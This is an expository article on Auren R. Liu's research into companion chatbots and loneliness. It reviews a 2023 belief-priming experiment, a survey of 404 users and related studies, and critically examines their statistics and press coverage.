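# Auren R. Liu: research on chatbot companionship and loneliness

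## Training, affiliation and research question

Auren R. Liu is a Ph.D. student in the Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology program and a research assistant at the MIT Media Lab. Liu studies how talking to chatbots affects loneliness. Much of this work concerns companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai, which are commercial products designed for lasting personal relationships with users. Liu has also studied ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people talk to in much the same way.

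Liu's main publications on the subject report a 2023 experiment on how beliefs about a chatbot shape people's experience of it, a survey of 404 companion chatbot users, and a four-week experiment with ChatGPT that the Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the chatbot's maker. Liu led the survey and was second author on both experiments. Before this research, Liu worked on tools for surgeons.

### From surgical navigation to chatbots

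Liu earned a B.S. in biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University, with minors in robotics, computer science and computer-integrated surgery, which uses imaging, tracking and robots to guide an operation. According to their MIT Media Lab profile, *Auren Liu*, they also did research on two surgical systems, one for the brain and one for the eye.

The brain project was an augmented reality system for ventriculostomy, in which a neurosurgeon pushes a catheter through the skull to drain cerebrospinal fluid and relieve pressure on the brain. Surgeons often do this at the bedside, where they cannot see the target. They estimate its position from landmarks on the outside of the head, and about a third of insertions miss. *An Interactive Mixed Reality Platform for Bedside Surgical Procedures* (Azimi, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes a headset that shows the target in place on the patient's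 head, using images taken before the procedure, and guides the surgeon along the correct path. In a user study, the headset improved accuracy by more than 35%, and users rated the system as easy to use. The team had a model skull for this work, and the abstract reports no trial in patients. Liu was the fifth of nine authors, and their share of the work is unclear. They were also the second of five authors on a two-page workshop paper, *Interactive Navigation System in Mixed-Reality for Neurosurgery* (Azimi, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

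For the eye project, Liu worked on a sonification system, which turns data into sound, so that surgeons could hear how deep the needle was during a subretinal injection. In this procedure, the surgeon places a drug underneath the retina, the thin light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a small error in depth puts the needle in the wrong tissue. The profile gives no date or technical detail for the project. A 2026 abstract from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), by a different team working on the same kind of problem, shows why sound is appealing here. Scanners can show the retina in cross-section during surgery, but the surgeon is already watching the eye through a microscope, and reading the scans takes sustained visual attention that sound does not require. That team's software finds the layers of the retina in the scans and treats them as a simulated physical object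 that produces sound in response to the needle's movement.

The earliest dated record of Liu's work on chatbots is *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which reports the belief experiment and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 2 October 2023. Four days later, Axios quoted Liu, a Media Lab researcher, in *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). "AI is only half of the human-AI interaction," they said, and complained that developers always see the problem as how to make AI better and faster, with fewer hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. Liu's later studies are mostly about the other half of the interaction, the person.

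Liu's reason for moving from operating rooms to chatbots is not on record. Their profile mentions an interest in how humanity and technology can "benefit from and improve each other", which is broad enough to cover both surgical headsets and chatbots but does not explain the change. A surgeon with a headset and a lonely person with a chatbot both have to decide how far to rely on a machine, but Liu does not make this connection in either of their Media Lab biographies.

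### Posts and collaborators

Liu's doctoral program, Medical Engineering and Medical Physics, is part of Health Sciences and Technology, which Harvard and MIT run jointly. Most chatbot research comes from computer science and psychology departments, so the program is an unusual base for it. No public source gives Liu's start date. The Media Lab still listed Liu as a graduate student in August 2026, and its news since then includes no change of position.

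Liu belongs to the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group, which builds technology to support the mind and studies how such technology affects it. The group's MIT Media Lab page lists projects including MemPal, an AI system that supports older adults' memory, and a 2025 study that used EEG sensors to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays, to study how using ChatGPT affected brain activity.

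Pattie Maes, Professor of Media Technology and holder of the Germeshausen chair at MIT, heads the group. Maes co-authored all three of Liu's main chatbot studies and is the only other person the MIT Media Lab lists on Liu's own project about loneliness.

Pat Pataranutaporn was first author of the belief experiment and a co-author of the other two studies. According to the experiment's MIT Media Lab page, they are now an assistant professor of media arts and sciences at MIT and hold a named career development chair.

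Cathy Mengying Fang led the work with OpenAI. The resulting paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has seven authors from the Media Lab and four from OpenAI. *Cathy Fang*, a speaker page from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes Fang as a Ph.D. student in Fluid Interfaces who works with mixed reality, AI and wearable devices. The latest event on that page is from June 2025, so Fang's position may have changed.

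Liu is also a founding member of Advancing Humans with AI (AHA), an MIT Media Lab research program on AI and human psychology. The program produced ImpactBench, which the Media Lab describes as an open benchmark of AI's impact on human well-being. Liu's list of Media Lab projects also includes research on communities of people with AI companions, a project on loneliness in older adults, and AI Wrapped, a tool that shows people how they used AI over the past year.

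### A question with a conditional answer

Liu's fullest public statement of their research question is the abstract for an online seminar of 4 June 2026, "How Does the Usage of Conversational AI Influence Loneliness?", published in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026). According to the abstract, the question has no clear answer beyond "it depends". The research must then find out what the answer depends on, and the abstract lists psychological factors, social factors and patterns of use.

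In statistical terms, Liu is looking for moderators, which are variables that change the strength or direction of the relationship between two others. Suppose that a month with a chatbot made half of its users two points less lonely on some scale and the other half two points more lonely. The average change would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If the first half had many friends and the second had few, the number of friends would be the moderator, and a researcher who measured it could find both effects.

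Liu also asks how any such effect comes about, which requires a mediator, a variable through which one thing is thought to affect another. For instance, if a chatbot took up evenings that its user would have spent with friends, and this made the user lonelier, time with friends would be a mediator. The same variable can be a mediator in one analysis and have a different role in another, so its role in each paper matters.

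The abstract describes two methods. The first is to survey real users for connections between loneliness and how they use their chatbots. The second is to run controlled studies that test possible mechanisms, including the user's perception of the chatbot and the effect of daily use. Surveys reach people who chose their chatbot and have used it for some time, but if heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely or they may have turned to it because they were lonely. A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can treat differences between the groups as effects of the conditions. But the participants use a chatbot because they are in a study, and for weeks rather than years.

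The seminar biography describes Liu as approaching loneliness "through the lens of public health". The case for this approach is the number of people involved. According to the abstract, loneliness affects about a third of people in industrialized countries, and *Investigating the Influence of Conversational AI Use on Emotional and Social Wellbeing*, MIT Media Lab's description of Liu's project, reports that Replika has more than 10 million users by the company's count. At that scale, even a small effect per person could matter, and so could harm to a minority that an average conceals. A therapist can ask whether a chatbot is good for one patient, but a public health researcher needs to know which people are at risk, how many there are, and what the effects depend on.

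### What the studies measure

Four terms recur in Liu's research. People use them interchangeably in everyday speech, but some of the findings make sense only if the reader distinguishes between them.

**Loneliness** is the subjective feeling of isolation, however many contacts a person has. Liu's studies measure it with the ULS-8, an eight-item short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire. People rate how often they feel each item, such as "I lack companionship", from 1 to 4. Totals run from 8 to 32, and a higher total means more loneliness. Some papers instead report the average per item, where a difference of 0.1 equals 0.8 points in the total, or less than one step on one item. The scale has no agreed score at which a person counts as lonely, so estimates of how many people are lonely, including the figure of a third, depend a good deal on the cutoff a researcher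 chooses.

**Social network size** is how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with and can rely on. It is measured with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6), which gerontologists developed to find isolated older people. The scale has three questions about relatives and three about friends. Those about relatives cover how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and could talk to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), so totals run from 0 to 30. A total below 12 is the usual warning sign of isolation. The total does not show the exact number of people in the network, because the same relative can be counted in three answers and the step from four points to five may represent several people.

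This scale measures the facts of a person's social life, while the ULS-8 measures how the person feels about it. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely while their social network stayed the same or even shrank. A study that used only one of the scales would miss the case where the network shrank, which critics of companion chatbots tend to fear.

**Problematic use** is compulsive or excessive chatbot use that harms the user's life. Spending long hours with a chatbot is not enough by itself. Liu's research measures problematic use with a scale adapted from the GPIUS2, a fifteen-item questionnaire on problematic internet use. One original item is "I have difficulty controlling the amount of time I spend online", and an adapted version asks about the chatbot instead. Other original items ask whether people go online for company when they feel isolated. If an adaptation keeps these items,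 lonely people will tend to score higher on problematic use partly because of them, which can inflate the correlation between loneliness and problematic use.

**Emotional dependence** means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. It often accompanies problematic use, but either can occur without the other. Someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes each night, and neglects nothing for it, may still be distraught when the company shuts the service down. Another person may lose hours of sleep to a chatbot out of habit but hardly miss it if it shuts down.

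All of these measures are self-reported. This is unavoidable for loneliness, which is a feeling. Self-reports are less reliable for network size, which people may misremember, and for problematic use, because people may not notice a compulsion or want to admit it.

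## The 2023 experiment on beliefs about a chatbot

In 2023 Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes tested whether a short description of a chatbot's motives changes how people experience it. They told some participants that the chatbot cared about its users, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. Psychologists call this priming, which means telling people something before an experience to shape how they interpret it. The chatbot itself worked the same way for everyone.

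The idea came partly from medicine. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn compares it to the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill helps patients who believe in it. Science fiction about AI companions also influenced it, and Finn directs a center for science and the imagination at Arizona State University. Liu and Pataranutaporn were co-lead authors, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, but the announcement doesn't specify who did what.

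### Design

The researchers randomly assigned 310 people to three groups. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* paraphrases what each group heard about the AI. The neutral group heard that it was an ordinary text completion program with no motives. The caring group heard that its training had given it empathy. The warned group heard that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. Liu told MIT News that choosing just three descriptions was hard, and that the team picked ones they thought matched the most common views of AI.

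About half of each group talked to ELIZA (150 people in total) and the other half to a chatbot built on GPT-3 (160 people). ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that picks out keywords in a message and returns a stock reply, often the user's own words turned into a question. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, writes by predicting how a text will continue. It is far more capable than ELIZA, though far less capable than the chatbots of 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, its users rated it above 5 for being repetitive. ELIZA's users rated it above 6 both for being repetitive and for not making sense.

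Everyone was asked to try out the chatbot as a mental health companion and decide whether to recommend it to a friend. The session lasted between 10 and 30 minutes. The MIT Media Lab team's supplement to the paper describes two kinds of conversation. Some people brought up their own mental health problems, either to talk about them or to see how the chatbot would respond. Others asked it directly what it could do.

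Afterward, participants reported whether they thought the chatbot had no motive, a caring one, a manipulative one or some other motive. They also rated it from 1 to 7 on about a dozen statements, including whether it was trustworthy, empathetic and effective at giving mental health advice. The questionnaire had items on personal connection and on wanting to talk again, but none on loneliness.

### Who believed the description

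According to MIT News, 88% of the caring group and 79% of the neutral group believed what they had heard, compared with 44% of the warned group. Axios reports 24% for the warned group.

Data in the supplement support the lower number. The supplement reports averages rather than counts, but each average is a whole-number total divided by the number of people, so a reader can work out the size of a group from enough averages for the same people. Across all the descriptions participants heard, about 16 GPT-3 users and 17 ELIZA users called their chatbot manipulative. Even if all 33 were among the 99 people in the warned group, only a third of that group would have believed the warning. The 88% can apply only to GPT-3, because by the same method only about 15 ELIZA users thought their chatbot cared.

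On either figure, most people rejected the warning, which contradicts Scientific American's statement that most people in all three groups had the experience they expected. Liu's explanation was that the warning had worked differently from the other descriptions: "we were priming them to form their own opinion." People who have learned to be suspicious may also distrust the warning. A simpler possibility is that people expected a sales pitch, presumably never got one, and took this as evidence that the chatbot was harmless.

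### How the ratings differed

The table gives the average ratings by the description people heard, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| The chatbot… | GPT-3, neutral | GPT-3, warned | GPT-3, caring | ELIZA, neutral | ELIZA, warned | ELIZA, caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| was empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
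| gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| gave a feeling of personal connection | 3.04 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 1.49 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

With GPT-3, the caring description raised empathy by about a point over the neutral one, and advice and connection by nearly as much. The warning lowered trust by 0.8 points and left the other ratings roughly unchanged. All four ratings differed significantly among the GPT-3 groups, but the researchers compared more than twenty measures, and some differences will appear by chance in that many comparisons. The results for trust and empathy (both p < 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the result for advice (p = 0.019) would not. Ratings of general helpfulness did not differ reliably.

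With ELIZA, none of the four ratings differed significantly. Its scores were already near the bottom of the scale, and a user who had been told that it cared would have found little in its replies to support this. *Silicon Souls*, an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, inserts ELIZA's name into a remark by Liu so that the remark attributes the larger effect to ELIZA, although the data show that its effect was smaller.

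The gaps are much wider when people are grouped by what they concluded about the chatbot. GPT-3 users who decided it cared gave it 5.17 for trust and 4.73 for advice, while those who decided it was manipulative gave it 2.38 and 2.13. The abstract on the paper's MIT Media Lab page leads with this comparison. But only the descriptions were randomly assigned. People reached their conclusions after the conversation, and someone who had a good talk with the chatbot may have inferred that it cared. The smaller differences in the table are therefore the better estimate of a description's effect.

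### Feedback between belief and conversation

The paper also proposes a feedback loop in which a user who believes the chatbot cares writes more warmly, the chatbot replies warmly, and the reply strengthens the belief. Suspicion reinforces itself in the same way. This could happen with GPT-3 because it continued the text it received, including the tone. ELIZA's stock replies allowed much less of this feedback.

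The researchers looked for the loop by running every message through two programs that score wording from negative to positive, then checking whether the scores rose or fell over a conversation. Among GPT-3 users who decided that the chatbot was manipulative, both sides of the conversation grew more negative by both programs' scores. Among those who decided that it cared, the chatbot's replies became slightly more positive, a trend that was significant with one program and just missed significance with the other. Those users' own messages showed no trend. ELIZA conversations had no trend that both programs detected.

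The evidence for a downward spiral is fairly clear, but the evidence for an upward one is weak. If warmth had been reinforcing itself, the users' wording should have become warmer too. MIT News presents both spirals as equally strong findings.

Even the downward spiral has two possible explanations, because these trends also group people by what they concluded about the chatbot. Suspicion may have made the conversation worse, or a conversation that went badly for some other reason may have made the user suspicious. The trend is based on only about 16 people. Comparing the randomly assigned neutral, caring and warned groups would distinguish between the two explanations, but the supplement's trends do not make that comparison.

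### Liu's interest in the question

Liu told The Tech in November 2023 that their interest came from life online. They liked writing to people and were curious about how people deal with "things that are not people". They pointed to online role-play, where someone may talk to a fictional character or act as one. They wanted to know how an AI can interact with a person, and whether the subjective experience of that interaction can be manipulated.

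Liu was already thinking about loneliness, and said one could argue that presenting an AI as more empathetic and understanding "would provide a real benefit to people who are feeling lonely". In the same interview they suggested that "we should prime users to be more wary" of commercial AI. These aims conflict, because the description that might comfort a lonely person is also the one a company would choose for its advertising. Few of the participants who heard a warning in the experiment believed it, which gives some reason to doubt that warnings would make users more wary.

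### From ratings to loneliness

The experiment shows that a description can change what people think of a chatbot after one short session. The researchers did not measure loneliness, so the results can't establish whether the description makes anyone less lonely. The nearest item, a feeling of personal connection, is a judgment about the chatbot, and a person could feel connected to it for half an hour and be just as lonely that evening. The participants were also reviewing a product for an imagined friend, not looking for company themselves.

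The ratings may also be unreliable because someone who has just read that an AI is empathetic may repeat that description when asked to rate it. The ELIZA results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because people could have repeated the description just as easily there and mostly did not. But ELIZA was so poor that they may have felt unable to repeat it, so repetition could still explain the GPT-3 ratings.

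Raising people's expectations of a system does not always improve their ratings of it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an AI placebo study with a computer mouse, people expected to do better when they thought AI was supporting them, but neither their performance nor their standard ratings of workload and usability improved. A mouse is a familiar tool with an obvious job. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot cares, so a description may have more influence on how people see a chatbot.

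The experiment also leaves open how the description's effect changes over time. At the start of a first conversation, the description is most of what a user knows about the chatbot. After a month they also have their own experience, which could weaken the description's influence or, if the feedback loop is real, reinforce it. The feedback claimed in the paper's abstract is only "over a short time", and the long term is left to further work.

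### Later studies of beliefs about AI

The closest later test is Banks and Li's *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). In it, 46 people read that a Replika character either had a mind and emotions or had neither, then talked to it for 15 minutes. People who read that it had a mind rated it higher on companionship that involves feeling in step with each other, but not on feeling inspired or improved by it. Most ratings were low in both groups, and checks on whether the descriptions had changed people's beliefs were inconclusive, so the study supports the 2023 result only tentatively.

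Larger studies give stronger evidence that descriptions matter, though they test something further from companionship. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people written descriptions of an AI but did not have them talk to a chatbot. Describing the AI as able to feel made people attribute more of a mind to it and show more moral concern for AI.

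In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) varied whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. The 492 participants exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. All the partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by people and some by a language model. Participants felt less close to partners labeled as AI and wrote them shorter answers, but still felt some closeness. Prepared answers cannot react to the user's tone, so belief can change both the user's experience and behavior without a feedback loop.

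People also bring their own beliefs to a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. The chatbots were GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, both far more capable than GPT-3, so the user's outlook still matters with better chatbots. Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a human.

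Studies that last days or weeks bear more directly on loneliness. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), an experiment with 52 people, participants rated AI as more empathetic after five days of friendly chats than after a period of journaling. Their trust in it did not differ, so a chatbot can apparently come to seem more empathetic without seeming more trustworthy. In the 2023 experiment, the two ratings had moved together.

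Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. In the authors' model, wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more humanlike, which in turn leads them to feel such effects. But the study did not randomly assign how humanlike people believed the chatbot to be, and this belief was unrelated to scores on a separate social health scale. People who thought well of the chatbot may also have overstated its benefits.

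The largest of these trials tested how a chatbot's behavior affects people's beliefs, the reverse of the 2023 experiment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. Those who talked to relationship-seeking versions came to see AI as more conscious than those who talked to relationship-avoiding versions did, by 11 points out of 100. Their belief that AI really is conscious was also 5 points higher. In a parallel trial with a single conversation, belief that AI really is conscious did not shift detectably.

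Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social networks with the same two scales that Liu uses. People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot for the month did no better on a combined score than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one, even though they felt more attached to their chatbot and saw it more as a friend.

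## The survey of 404 companion chatbot users

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), Liu's main first-author paper, reports a survey of 404 people who already used companion chatbots in their own time. The survey measured their loneliness to find out whether heavier users are lonelier, and whether the answer depends on the user. Participants in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, talked to a chatbot at the researchers' request, for half an hour at most.

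The paper changed considerably before publication. The first preprint, from October 2024, had a fourth author, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, who has warned that artificial companions lower people's expectations of relationships. Its abstract focused on a correlation between long chatbot sessions and loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) revised the preprint, *Chatbot Companionship*, in December 2024. Turkle was no longer listed, and the new abstract focused on the finding that chatbot use does not directly predict loneliness. The final version, published on 15 October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, has more discussion of ethics and a fuller analysis of participants' written answers.

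### Who took part

The team recruited through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid survey takers. Participants had to be adults who were fluent in English and had used a companion chatbot at least once a week for at least a month. A researcher read each applicant's description of their experience and removed people who used chatbots only for practical tasks, such as coding.

Participants were 18 to 73 years old, most often in their early thirties. About 94% lived in the United States, 66% were white and 60% were men. The participants were probably older than the typical user, since Liu and colleagues describe Character.ai's main audience as 18 to 24 and Replika's as 25 to 30.

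The most common chatbot was Snapchat's My AI, with 31.6% of answers, followed by Character.ai (30.4%) and Replika (22.6%). My AI is an assistant inside a messaging app, so it fits the definition of a companion chatbot only loosely. A typical session lasted half an hour or less in 78% of answers and more than two hours in under 2%, so the survey provides little information about very heavy users.

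The team aimed for at least 385 people, the number that gives a 5% margin of error. That calculation assumes a random sample of chatbot users, but the participants came from a paid panel, which is not a random sample. The survey also left out people who had stopped using companion chatbots. If people tend to quit chatbots that make them lonelier, a survey of current users will make chatbots look better than they are.

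### Why people used the chatbots

Liu and colleagues write that only 12.24% of participants first sought out a chatbot for companionship, and that 9.86% continued for that reason. The published sentence compares two different reasons, and its percentages are shares of answers, not of participants. In the preprint, 12.24% is the figure for coping with loneliness, and companionship is a separate answer with 9.86%. Under the preprint's labels, coping with loneliness fell from 12.24% of answers about starting to 6.92% of answers about continuing.

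These are also percentages of answers, not people. Participants could choose several reasons, so the share of people who chose each reason was higher. The paper does not give that share, but readers can work it out because each percentage must come from a whole number of answers. A total of 1,078 answers, or about 2.7 per person, reproduces all six percentages for starting to use a chatbot.

| Reason for starting | Share of answers | Share of people (calculated) |
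|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about AI | 30.89% | 82% |
| Fun and entertainment | 26.35% | 70% |
| Creative purposes | 17.81% | 48% |
| Coping with loneliness | 12.24% | 33% |
| Improving social skills | 7.24% | 19% |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 3.53% | 9% |

About a third of participants started using a chatbot partly to cope with loneliness. By the same method, 31% continued for companionship and 22% to cope with loneliness. Curiosity and fun were the most common reasons, as the team concluded, but many participants also had social reasons.

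The error has spread to press coverage. According to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 12% of the users were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness and 14% discussed personal issues and mental health. The 14% is also a share of answers, and the share of users who discussed these topics works out to about 43%.

Participants gave varied social reasons in their written answers. One started using Replika when they were lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another, who is autistic, found that practicing conversation with chatbots helped.

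### Time with the chatbot and loneliness

People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (r = 0.101, p = 0.042), but session length and loneliness shared only about 1% of their variation (r² ≈ 0.01). How often people used a chatbot was not significantly correlated with loneliness (r = 0.053, p = 0.287).

The team then used multiple regression, which estimates how loneliness relates to each of several factors when the others stay the same. They put the measures on a common scale, so that a coefficient of 0.3 means that a person one standard deviation higher on that factor tends to be 0.3 standard deviations lonelier. This part of the result shows session length and the four factors with p-values below 0.001:

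Loneliness = 0.358 × neuroticism − 0.316 × social network size + 0.166 × problematic use − 0.147 × agreeableness + 0.060 × session length + other terms

Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety and other negative feelings. After accounting for the other factors, session length was not significantly associated with loneliness (p = 0.126), so the weak link between them could be due to chance.

The full model explains about half of the variation in loneliness, a figure featured prominently in the abstract. How much people use chatbots accounts for very little of this. Taken alone, neuroticism accounts for about 28% of the variation in loneliness and social network size for about 26%, though the two overlap. Psychologists already knew that anxious people with few friends tend to be lonely, whether or not they use a chatbot.

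In the preprint, lonelier people were more agreeable (r = 0.333), and the team noted that this disagreed with earlier research. In the published paper, lonelier people were less agreeable (r = −0.333), which agrees with that research. The negative correlation also fits the regression, which is the same in both versions, so the preprint's sign was probably a mistake.

### Problematic use as a mediator

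Session length did not predict loneliness in the full model, but it may be connected to loneliness through problematic use. People with longer sessions reported more problematic use, which was in turn associated with greater loneliness. The team multiplied these two links to estimate the indirect effect at 0.0183, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0027 to 0.0403.

The interval excludes zero, but the effect is tiny. If a standard deviation of loneliness were six points on the ULS-8, sessions one standard deviation longer would be associated with about a tenth of a point more loneliness by this route. The total effect of session length, across all routes, was not significant.

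Liu and colleagues suggest that longer use creates more opportunities for unhealthy habits, which worsen loneliness. But participants answered every question at one time, so the data would look much the same if lonely people turned to chatbots compulsively and therefore had longer sessions. Part of the link between unhealthy use and loneliness may also come from the questionnaire itself. The team cut the GPIUS2 to six items but tried to keep each of its themes, so some of the items about seeking company probably remained.

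The survey found no sign of an effect through a shrinking social network, the other route that critics fear. The indirect effect through network size was 0.0007, with an interval that included zero. The published discussion still states that use is negatively associated with network size. But network size is not among the significant correlations the preprint lists for session length or frequency, so the reported results do not support that statement.

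### Attachment to a close person as a moderator

The team found one moderator, social attraction to a close person, which means wanting to be friends and spend time with them. The coefficient for session length was 0.060 at average social attraction, about 0.114 at one standard deviation above average, and about 0.006 at one below. Longer sessions therefore went with slightly more loneliness among people who were strongly drawn to someone close to them, and with almost no difference in loneliness among people who were not. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group may feel that time with a chatbot is time away from someone they value.

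That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The interaction was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the team found it by testing one interaction after another and keeping the significant ones, without correcting the p-values for this search. The preprint also gives two different values for this interaction, and its conclusion mentions another interaction, with neuroticism, that is missing from the final model. Both discrepancies are probably left over from earlier models.

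The team call the model exploratory and urge caution. They list as one of its weaknesses that so many predictors could hide a real effect. For this result, a false positive is the more serious risk.

### Seven groups of users

Liu's team also sorted participants into seven groups using K-means clustering. The team chose the number of groups, and the algorithm placed each person in the group whose average member they most resembled. In the table, every column after the share column shows how many standard deviations a group was above or below the average participant.

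| Group | Share | Session length | Frequency | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate | 23.0% | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled Dependent | 18.3% | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely Light | 14.6% | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely Moderate | 13.6% | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-Wary Light | 11.9% | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially Challenged Frequent | 10.9% | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
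| Disengaged Light | 7.7% | −0.60 | −2.20 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

Some of the names are misleading. Lonely Light Users had longer sessions than Lonely Moderate Users, and Socially Challenged Frequent Users used chatbots only slightly more often than average. "Dependent" refers to a high level of problematic use, since the survey had no separate measure of emotional dependence.

Liu and colleagues call the contrast between Fulfilled Dependent and Lonely Moderate Users the most striking. Both groups scored high on problematic use, but Fulfilled Dependent Users were slightly less lonely than average, while Lonely Moderate Users were much lonelier. The team conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to very different outcomes. However, the two groups' use differed in session length, with Fulfilled Dependent Users having significantly longer sessions, by almost a full standard deviation.

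The label "fulfilled" is also generous. According to the published paper, this group reported positive effects on their dealings with other people. The preprint's account is more mixed: they found talking to people easier and more enjoyable, but were less interested in doing it. The preprint also gives the two groups identical percentages, to two decimal places, for reasons, topics and choice of chatbot. At least one set must be a copying error, so readers can't compare the groups' motives.

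Well-Adjusted Moderate Users and Lonely Light Users are a better example of groups with similar use. They did not differ significantly in session length or frequency, but their loneliness differed by more than a standard deviation. The lonelier group was also more neurotic and had lower self-esteem. This fits the correlations, in which the amount of use poorly predicted loneliness. The two groups may have been just as far apart before they ever used a chatbot, so the gap does not establish that chatbots affected them differently.

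The seven groups are also unlikely to be distinct types of people. A silhouette score compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the groups overlap. The average score was −0.0413, so participants were, on average, slightly closer to another group than to their own. This is odd because K-means assigns people to the nearest group. The team may have calculated the score on different variables from those they used for the grouping.

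The team reply that overlap is common in psychological data, and they cite tests in which the groups differed significantly in loneliness, problematic use and amount of use. But these same measures had guided the grouping, because the team selected characteristics partly for their correlation with them, then condensed those characteristics into ten components. The papers don't make clear whether the loneliness score itself was an input, but closely related characteristics such as perceived social support (r = −0.679 with loneliness) met the criterion. Groups formed this way will almost automatically differ in loneliness.

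Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of groups partly by judgment. They describe seven groups but twice refer to a "6-cluster solution". They present the groups as a starting point and ask other researchers to check whether they reappear in a new sample.

### Proposals for safer design

Liu and colleagues regard the Lonely Moderate, Lonely Light and Socially Challenged Frequent groups, which together make up 39% of the sample, as especially vulnerable. They suggest that companies assess users' risk, adapt the chatbot's interface to promote healthy habits, and step in with usage limits, mental health resources or encouragement to see other people. They also call for evidence-based regulation and argue that a product encouraging emotional attachment creates duties like those of a counselor.

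The survey best supports assessing risk by problematic use, which correlated with loneliness at 0.365, far more strongly than session length did. A few questions about loss of control would therefore identify lonely users better than measuring session length. They would not identify which users the chatbot had made lonely or who would become lonelier later.

The survey offers little support for usage limits. All three vulnerable groups had average or short sessions, and the group with the longest sessions was less lonely than average. A cap on session length would mostly affect people the team describes as fulfilled. But the survey did not measure total time spent with chatbots, and a limit might still help someone who has lost control of their use.

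Encouraging human contact makes sense given the strong link between small social networks and loneliness, but nobody in the survey received such encouragement, so its effect is unknown. An interface that adapts to the type of user would first have to identify the type, which is difficult when the groups overlap this much. The team also notes that it did not ask whether participants were receiving mental health treatment or had been advised against using AI companions, both of which matter in deciding who needs help.

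### A later survey of Character.ai users

The survey measured use mainly by session length, which does not distinguish an hour of storytelling from an hour of seeking comfort. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made that distinction in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.ai, 237 of whom also donated their chats. The study's measure of well-being combined loneliness with life satisfaction, mood, social support and belonging.

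More intense use was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27), but using chatbots mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (β = −0.48). Averaging over all users would obscure both associations, which may help explain why Liu's team found so little connection between session length and loneliness. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the intensity scale included emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent with them.

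Zhang and colleagues also found that people use chatbots more socially than their stated reasons suggest. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. People in Liu's survey who said they started using chatbots out of curiosity may also have continued for more personal reasons.

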